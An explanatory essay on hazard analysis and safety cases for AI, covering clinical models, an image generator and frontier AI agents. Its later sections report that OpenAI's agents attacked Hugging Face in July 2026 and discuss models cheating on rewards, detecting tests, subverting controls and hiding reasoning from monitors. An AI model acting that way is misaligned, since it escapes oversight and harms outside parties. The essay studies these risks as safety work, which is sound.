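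They considered only one hazard, which they took from medical knowledge rather than from a systematic analysis, and assumed for the paper that this part of the work had been done properly. They discussed the evidence a safety case would need but did not write one. Jia had already published the case study with other colleagues, so it illustrates the three layers but does not test whether separate teams of engineers and machine-learning specialists work better when they use the layers.

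Engineers could have tried to control the hazard from outside the model. McDermid and Jia suggest a separate monitor for kinds of machine learning in which a safety constraint is hard to build into training. A monitor that blocked every change above 0.75 would bring the rate to zero without anyone having to understand the model. But with the original policy it would intervene for 350 patients in every 1,000, and staff would probably soon lose patience with it. With the modified policy it would intervene for 79. Improving the model therefore makes the monitor more practical, and the monitor deals with the cases that training did not remove. It might also block a change that a patient urgently needed, so a doctor would have to be able to override it.

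The approach also fits awkwardly with existing standards, which rank systems by risk and require stricter techniques for the riskier ones. McDermid and Jia saw how to keep such a ranking for the code but found no obvious way to rank training techniques by how much risk each removes.

A joint team from Imperial College London and York later examined another sepsis model, the AI Clinician, and defined four clinical hazards instead of one (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on using AI to individualise fluid treatment is still retrospective. It concludes that AI is acceptable as an aid to doctors but should not act unsupervised until the evidence is stronger.

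### STPA on an alarm for premature babies

STPA is meant to help people find hazards they don't already know about, whereas McDermid and Jia started with a known one. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on three AI systems and adapted its instructions for people who work in machine learning.

One of the three is an early-warning model that a Dutch hospital was developing to detect late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm the infection only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has harmful side effects. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. At the time of the analysis it ran in *shadow mode*, making predictions that doctors did not use.

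The analysts asked what the people involved valued and could lose. They listed the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of patients' privacy. The adapted instructions suggest listing four to six losses and never more than ten. The analysts then drew three boundaries, around data collection, model development and the model's use on the ward, and analysed each one separately.

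One hazard was that a doctor on the ward could misunderstand the model's output, then wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or diagnose it too late. A less obvious hazard came from the data. Some entries in a baby's record may exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain test mainly when they suspect an infection, the order itself predicts sepsis. A model that relies on it could score very well on past records but never raise an alarm before a doctor suspects sepsis.

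**Control structure.** Next, the analysts drew the control diagram, in which arrows for commands point down and arrows for information about the results point up. They needed two versions for the ward, because the position of the alarm depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is information, and the doctor is at the top. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctor. A false alarm then leads much more directly to unnecessary treatment, even though the model is just as accurate.

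**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then checked how each command could lead to a hazard. Two of the commands show the pattern:

| | Doctor orders a blood test | Model raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An infected baby goes untested | A baby at high risk triggers no alarm |
| Given wrongly | A healthy baby has an unnecessary test | A baby at low risk triggers an alarm |
| Wrong time | The test comes too late, or too early to be useful | The alarm comes after the time for early treatment |

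STPA also covers commands that last too long or stop too soon, which matter more for a continuous infusion than for a single test. The analysts recorded each unsafe action with its controller, circumstances and resulting hazard, so that a reader could trace it back to a loss. They found 12 unsafe actions on the ward, 12 in model development and nine in data collection.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts looked for ways each unsafe action could happen. A doctor might take the absence of an alarm as a sign that a baby is well, and so delay a test she would otherwise have ordered. Doctors who get frequent false alarms could start to ignore true ones. Engineers might choose the model's features without consulting doctors, and build a model whose output nobody on the ward can interpret.

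Following the instructions should produce two to five scenarios for each unsafe action, or between 66 and 165 scenarios for 33 unsafe actions. STPA does not estimate their likelihood. A hospital could start with the scenarios that lead to a baby's death, but it would probably still have a long list and little help in deciding which to address first. The adapted instructions also exclude writing safety requirements, a step that McDermid and Jia took.

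### What the analysis added to model tests

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that the sepsis model could perform acceptably when tested alone while doctors still misread its alarms. This is very plausible, and the experiments with biased diagnostic models suggest how easily it could happen. But the three researchers did not test the model alone for comparison, so they show that STPA can identify this possibility, but not that other methods would have missed it.

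Some of the hazards in their analysis also raise questions about the model itself. A researcher could test whether the sepsis model relies on doctors' earlier suspicions by removing the entries that may reflect them, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

Their analysis of an insulin system shows STPA's strength more clearly. In this Canadian research project, a learned agent sets the dose for a person with diabetes, a pump delivers it and a sensor reports the person's glucose level back to the agent. No human approves each dose. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in this part of the system. In one scenario, the sensor takes readings more or less often than expected. Each device could be working as its maker intended while the agent sets doses from readings it misinterprets. Even a thorough test of the agent alone would miss this if it used readings at the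 expected rate.

The diagram also showed that the patient had no direct way to give the agent or the pump information. A patient who recognised the early symptoms of low blood sugar could not report them through the system. The project was still at the research stage, so its developers had time to decide whether to change that.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe a kind of scenario they consider unique to AI, in which developers retrain or extend a system and its capabilities outgrow its safeguards. It is not strictly unique, since the software that destroyed Ariane 5 had been safe on Ariane 4. But the problem is probably more common with learned models, because developers retrain them often and may not know everything a new version can do. If a hospital's dosing tool has been retrained since last year, last year's safety analysis may well no longer apply.

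### An image generator and its filters

The third system in *From Silos to Systems* produces images from written descriptions. Its analysis came from an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both FMEA and STPA to the same product, using information from 15 artists and eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. The losses included creativity, diversity and reputation, so the study also shows how the methods work when nobody is likely to be physically hurt.

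Rismani and colleagues examined three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The lists were never meant to be complete and many entries overlap, so the equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. The methods differ in what their entries describe. FMEA goes through a process step by step, so most of its results concern a step that does too little, too much or nothing at all. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. Marginalised groups often invent new words, so the product might not recognise words used by artists from those groups.

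STPA also found the problem with new words, along with problems in coordination between teams. The team responsible for ethics and safety might send its requirements for the filters too late for the product team to include them. The product team might also adjust the model without knowing which images the final filter blocks, because nobody has arranged to tell them. No test of the model would reveal either problem, although both could affect what the model learns or produces.

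Rismani and colleagues describe several findings as new because they had not seen them in published research or the media. That is weak evidence that problems inside companies are new, because companies usually keep such matters confidential, as the researchers acknowledge. The developers may already have known about the late requirements. It is also unclear whether the word filter has the fault, because the analysis relied on a public description of how another developer had prepared its data. Passing a list of recent words through a real filter could settle this fairly quickly.

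The analysis needed no detailed knowledge of the model, which they present as an advantage. That helps at the beginning of a project, when there may be no model to test. But it also means that the results are only possibilities, and a developer needs evidence about the actual filters and model to find out which are real.

### An AI agent inside its developer's company

Unlike the hospital alarm and the image generator, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to defeat their safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a case closer to that attack. It starts from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that helps with research inside the company that built it. The sketch depends on *AI control*, the use of safeguards that should hold even if the agent tries to get around them.

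Most of the gaps Mylius found were in the arrangements around the agent. In some, a technical weakness mattered only because a person could also make a mistake. Others could arise even when every part worked as designed. Some gaps were organisational, because pressure to finish research could make people slower to take a precaution. The investigations at OpenAI ten months later found a similar mixture of technical weaknesses, human decisions and unclear procedures. This resemblance is some evidence for the method, but it does not show that STPA would have prevented the attack.

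Mylius's results are qualitative, with no estimate of how likely each gap is or how much risk closing it would remove. Mylius also did not compare the cost of the analysis with that of the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies already use. Nobody was asked to examine the same case without STPA, so the claim that the method finds causes that less structured reviews may miss is reasonable but untested. Mylius had no real system to examine, so the diagram shows how the safeguards should work and may leave out how busy employees would actually use them.

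As evidence of how much effort STPA takes, Mylius cites a trial at Google that did not involve AI. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have allowed it to prevent at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for a small effort, although Google made the judgement itself and in hindsight.

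### Who did the trials and what changed

| Trial | Who did the analysis | Comparison | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDermid and Jia | Two computer scientists at York | The model before and after the change, and clinicians | None reported | A research model made fewer sudden changes |
| Rismani, Dobbe and Moon | The lead author, with advice from developers and co-authors | None | Regular meetings over seven or eight months for the insulin system | Lists of hazards and adapted instructions |
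| Rismani and colleagues | The lead author, with comments from three co-authors | FMEA and STPA by the same person | 10 to 12 hours per method and stage | Lists of hazards |
| Mylius | One researcher | None | None reported | Suggestions for a pilot at an AI company |

None of these trials led to a reported change in a product that people were using. Most of the concrete evidence about STPA that practitioners asked for in the 2022 interviews is still missing.

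Applying two methods to three stages of the image generator took between 60 and 72 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops. A large AI company could easily spend that much time, even if it repeated the work after every important update. Investigating dozens of scenarios afterwards and persuading busy teams to act on them may take more work.

The analysts were mostly people who already favoured the methods. Dobbe had argued for system safety in AI before helping to try it out, and Rismani led both of the broader studies. One person applied both FMEA and STPA to the image generator, so the second analysis could benefit from the first. But the trials may also understate what the methods can find, because none of the people who analysed the image generator had ten years' experience in safety engineering. An experienced engineer with full access to the product might have found more.

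A list of hazards also gives no indication of how many are missing from it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts could work separately and compare their results. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population they cannot count directly, and it would work roughly like this for hazards:

estimated total = hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B ÷ hazards found by both

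Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the teams' chances of finding a hazard are independent, and some hazards are hard for everyone to see.

A trial could extend the comparison to the dispute between the communities. One team would use STPA on an AI product, and another would spend the same number of hours testing the model and examining its internals. A developer could plant faults in the model and in the way people use it, then count how many each team found and how many false leads it pursued. The teams could then exchange results and work together for a second period. If the engineers were right that model research adds little to system safety, they would learn of few new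 hazards from the exchange.

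## Safety cases and standards as shared work

Engineers and model researchers who exchange findings need a shared document for them. Safety engineers already use one, the safety case, and AI developers have been adopting it since 2024. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that critics thought fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to assess their systems thoroughly. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

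### A safety case for the dosing tool

A safety case has four parts:

- A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pump never exceeds the maximum rate".
- *Evidence* is a result or record that bears on the claim, such as a test of the pump.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient.
- The *scope* is the set of conditions in which the case holds.

A safety case's top-level claim has to be about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues would not accept "the developer tested the system with the best available methods", because a system can pass the best available tests and still be dangerous. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

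For the hospital, the claim might be that the dosing tool adds no unacceptable risk when nurses use version 3 for adults in one intensive care unit, with the pump's rate limit switched on. The hospital could divide it into seven sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The hospital has identified the hazards that matter | STPA with nurses, doctors and engineers; incident reports |
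| 2. The model recommends an acceptable dose often enough | Model evaluation on patients like those in the unit |
| 3. The model recommends a dangerously low dose for at most 3% of women and at most 3% of men | Bias audit |
| 4. The model does not rely on irrelevant features, such as which laboratory machine produced a result | Interpretability result, checked by changing the inputs |
| 5. The right data reach the model, on time and in the right units | Tests of the connected system |
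| 6. A nurse or the pump stops a dangerous dose in time | Simulations with wrong recommendations; pump tests |
| 7. The hospital will notice if the tool, the patients or working habits change | Monitoring plan with a named person in charge |

Research on the model supplies the main evidence for sub-claims 2, 3 and 4. It can help with some of the others, for example by showing which wrong recommendations to use in the simulations, but it cannot establish any of them. It also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, which the hospital's management must decide after hearing from staff and patients.

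The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose an audit of 400 women finds dangerously low recommendations for eight of them, or 2%. That is below the 3% limit in sub-claim 3, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the audit covered 2,000 women and found the same 2% rate, the upper end would fall to about 2.6%. The hospital would also need to show that the women in the audit resemble its own patients and that the auditors tested version 3.

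*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats this kind of gap as a reason to make safety cases stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if all its supporting premises are true. "The audit found 2%" does not imply "the rate on our ward is below 3%". Adding the missing premises makes the step valid and shows the hospital what other evidence it must collect.

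Small doubts also accumulate. If the hospital is 95% confident of each of the seven sub-claims and the doubts are independent, its confidence that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If no two sub-claims can be false together, it is 65%. A reviewer who finds each row convincing on its own could approve a case with about a one in three chance of containing a false claim. A false sub-claim does not always lead to harm, since the pump may still block the dose, but the hospital should know which errors its other safeguards would catch.

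### The move to frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed safety cases for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Several developers already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies that state which dangerous capabilities would require extra precautions. But a safety case applies to one system, and it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds is safe enough.

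The sketch uses an *inability argument*: the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below 10⁻⁷ per year. The evidence includes consultations with experts, tests for dangerous capabilities, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case expires once improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.

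The target is far stricter than this evidence can support. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability, and that a model with that capability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing such an event. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per year, a hundred times the limit, even if the model is otherwise harmless. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it would be adequate. But a developer who copied its format could easily end up with a precise target and no way to show that the model meets it.

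Safety engineers soon raised broader concerns. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, written for a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) asked what the system is and how good it has to be. They worried that developers were drawing the system's boundary too narrowly and saying too little about which risks people should tolerate. In the hospital's case, a narrow boundary would leave only sub-claims 2 to 4.

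### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all from York, made the most detailed criticism of what they call alignment safety cases, the ones produced by frontier developers and researchers close to them. Their main complaint is that these cases begin too late. Developers train a model, test it, and argue that they may release it because they found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of it.

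They also found these gaps:

- *Hazards.* One influential paper counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage is that large.
- *Hazard logs.* Engineers keep a running list of hazards and what they have done about each one. Developers publish much of the relevant information in system cards and blog posts, but not in this form.
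- *Derived safety requirements.* Engineers in other industries can draw on established standards when they set these. Developers of frontier AI have few such standards to work from.
- *Arguments.* In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between.
- *Organisation.* Another paper implies that a company's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they probably matter more as capabilities grow.

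The first gap is the most harmful, because a developer who finds a hazard after training has fewer ways to remove it. For example, McDermid and Jia could add their remedy for sudden dose changes to the sepsis model only by retraining it.

Their example is less convincing than their criticism. Its top-level goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers only two hazardous events, both taken from earlier work on alignment safety cases: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The supporting evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular model. The example shows how to lay out a case that covers development as well as release, but it does not show what hazard analysis would have added.

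Their treatment of extreme risks also has a gap. They observe that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes a system unacceptable. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop when another precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so a company can use this principle only if it treats the harm as finite, however large.

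In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the difficulty more on the technology. A large model lacks a precise specification and often has capabilities that its developers discover only after training. Often there is no correct answer to test against, so developers can only compare the model with the people or software it replaces. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

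They offer reusable templates, including ones for comparing risks and for updating a case after a change. They also propose three tools: one that helps developers build a case, one that lets a regulator or auditor check it, and a registry that stores approved versions. If a hospital's tool relies on a rented language model, its safety case might cover version 3, but the supplier could replace that version overnight. The hospital's contract could require the supplier to give warning before changing the model.

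A comparison with the old system can be weak evidence that a new one is safe, because the old system may never have been shown to be safe. If nurses without the tool choose a dangerous dose for 5% of patients, a tool that does so for 4% is an improvement, but the hospital still has to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of engineering's quantitative methods, including formal proofs, will be hard to apply to large models. But developers could start keeping a hazard log and naming a person who accepts the remaining risk now, since neither requires knowing how a network works.

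### OpenAI's safety cases since September 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, states that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

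The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for developers to avoid rewarding models that cheat, to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. The managers who run the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run should pause automatically.

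These measures address much of what went wrong in July, when staff saw warnings but testing continued. They also partly answer the complaint that safety cases begin too late. To turn these measures into a safety case, OpenAI would still have to argue that together they reduce the risk enough, and state how much reduction is enough.

OpenAI has since described the process further:

- It resumed training on 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.
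- On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to carry out assessments that complement its safety cases.
- On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The September guidelines covered only training, but OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.
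- By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability limit. It left open who would enforce this.

None of these announcements is a safety case, so outsiders can see that OpenAI has a process but cannot judge the arguments it produces.

The outside assessments give a better idea of what those arguments might contain. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research will test: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of detected attempts is weak evidence that there were none. A good safety case would show this dependence, so that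 a problem with the monitors would also reduce confidence in the record of internal use.

The assessors' access is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, carried by Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused.

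These limits matter because staff knew of the warnings that preceded the July attack. An assessor with every version of the model but no access to internal discussions could miss the same kind of failure again. All four organisations also specialise in studying AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on alignment, monitoring and models' internals. Someone with a background in aviation or nuclear safety might ask more about staffing, alarms and who can stop a run.

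### Whether safety cases prevent harm

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, citing a 2021 paper by Habli, who later helped write *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but the years they have spent on them may bias their judgment. Industries with safety cases also have inspectors, standards and experienced staff, so a low accident rate does not show which of these prevented accidents.

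Leveson is among the critics who think safety cases can create false confidence. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas people doing hazard analysis start by asking how it could do harm. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had failed to identify the danger, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, resulting in what engineers call "paper safety".

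Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection. He thinks safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism applies to alignment safety cases that developers write at the end, whereas developers preparing a proper case collect evidence about risks throughout development. Safety cases should work this way, but the Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to collect evidence throughout.

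A better reply is to make someone look for flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a step in the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. For sub-claim 6, a defeater might be that nurses in the simulation knew they were being watched. Another proposal is for a second team to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair point about the term's history, but it isn't a reason for a developer to avoid paying a second team to argue the other side.

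Researchers could test whether the format helps by planting several serious flaws in the evidence for a real system, then giving it to reviewers either as a safety case or as an ordinary technical report. If reviewers of the safety case found fewer flaws or became more confident without good reason, Greenblatt would have a strong point. Such a trial would measure how well people detect errors, which is easier to observe than whether the format prevents accidents.

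### Standards for learned components

Four documents set out how to include a machine-learning component in a safety argument:

| Document | What developers do about the component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Go through six stages, from safety requirements to integration, and write part of the argument at each | Free, voluntary guidance that York published in 2021 |
| UL 4600 | Include the component in a safety case for the whole autonomous product and have an independent assessor check it | Voluntary standard; third edition in 2023 |
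| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classify it by its role in safety and by whether known methods can assure it | Technical report from 2024, with information but no binding requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive requirements from the vehicle's hazards, justify the data, and argue that the component meets the requirements | Provisional specification for road vehicles, from December 2024 |

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) describes the work most clearly. First, engineers describe the system and the safety requirements the component must help to meet. Second, they and the developers translate these into measurable requirements, such as the 3% limit on dangerously low doses. Third, the developers justify their data, for example by showing that it includes enough women with kidney disease. Fourth, they train the model. Fifth, they test it on data the people who trained it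 have not seen. Sixth, they connect it to the rest of the system and test it there.

AMLAS begins after somebody has analysed the system's hazards. If the analysts forgot that records might store weights in pounds, a developer could follow all six AMLAS stages correctly and still deliver a dangerous tool.

UL 4600 covers the whole product and includes long lists of topics that a safety case must address, which are meant to make omissions less likely. The manufacturer chooses the methods and must justify them. This suits a fast-moving technology, but the result depends heavily on how competent and independent the assessor is.

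A useful first step, drawn from ISO/IEC TR 5469, is to ask what a system's safety depends on. A learned component that makes safety decisions needs much stronger assurance than one that engineers have separated from every safety function. According to the report, no known set of methods is enough for some components. The committee has started work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain requirements. Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside their existing safety standards. ISO issues such specifications for three years at a time, so it has to extend, replace or withdraw this one by the end of 2027.

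Frontier developers cite a different kind of standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet that standard without showing that a particular model is safe in a particular use. Feakins and colleagues suggest something closer to *safety integrity levels*, which specify how far a safeguard must reduce a risk. Developers already assign levels to their models, but they do so mainly according to what the models can do. An integrity level for the barriers around OpenAI's agents would instead limit how often an agent may get through, and testers could then try to show that the barriers fail to meet that limit.

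### Who does what

McDermid and Jia assigned work to three layers of a system. A safety case also needs people to challenge the work and to accept the remaining risk. For the two systems discussed most often so far, the jobs could look like this:

| Job | Hospital dosing tool | AI agents in training |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazards | A safety engineer, with nurses, doctors and patients | Safety engineers and security staff, with researchers who know what models tend to try |
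| Turn hazards into model requirements | The safety engineer and the model's developers, together | Safety engineers and alignment researchers, together |
| Supply the evidence | Model researchers for sub-claims 2 to 4; hospital staff for the rest | Alignment researchers on the agents' conduct; security staff on isolation and alarms |
| Challenge the evidence | A reviewer whom neither the vendor nor the project team chose | Outside assessors from both communities, with access to staff |
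| Accept the remaining risk | The hospital's management | Senior managers who can each veto the run |

The second job most needs the two communities to work together. An engineer might write that the model must never recommend a dangerous dose. A model researcher would reply that no test can show "never", and ask how large an error is dangerous, for which patients and how often. They would arrive at the 3% limit by discussing these questions. The engineer can justify the limit only by knowing which errors the nurse and the pump will catch, and the researcher can say whether the available data are good enough to test it.

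Researchers also have to report their findings back to the engineers. Suppose the bias audit shows that the model does well for women overall but badly for women who have recently given birth, a group nobody had considered. The researcher enters this in the hazard log. The engineer works out whether the nurse would notice the error, and finds that the pump's limit would not help because it stops only doses that are too high. Until the developers have fixed the model, the hospital can stop using the tool for these patients and have a doctor set their doses.
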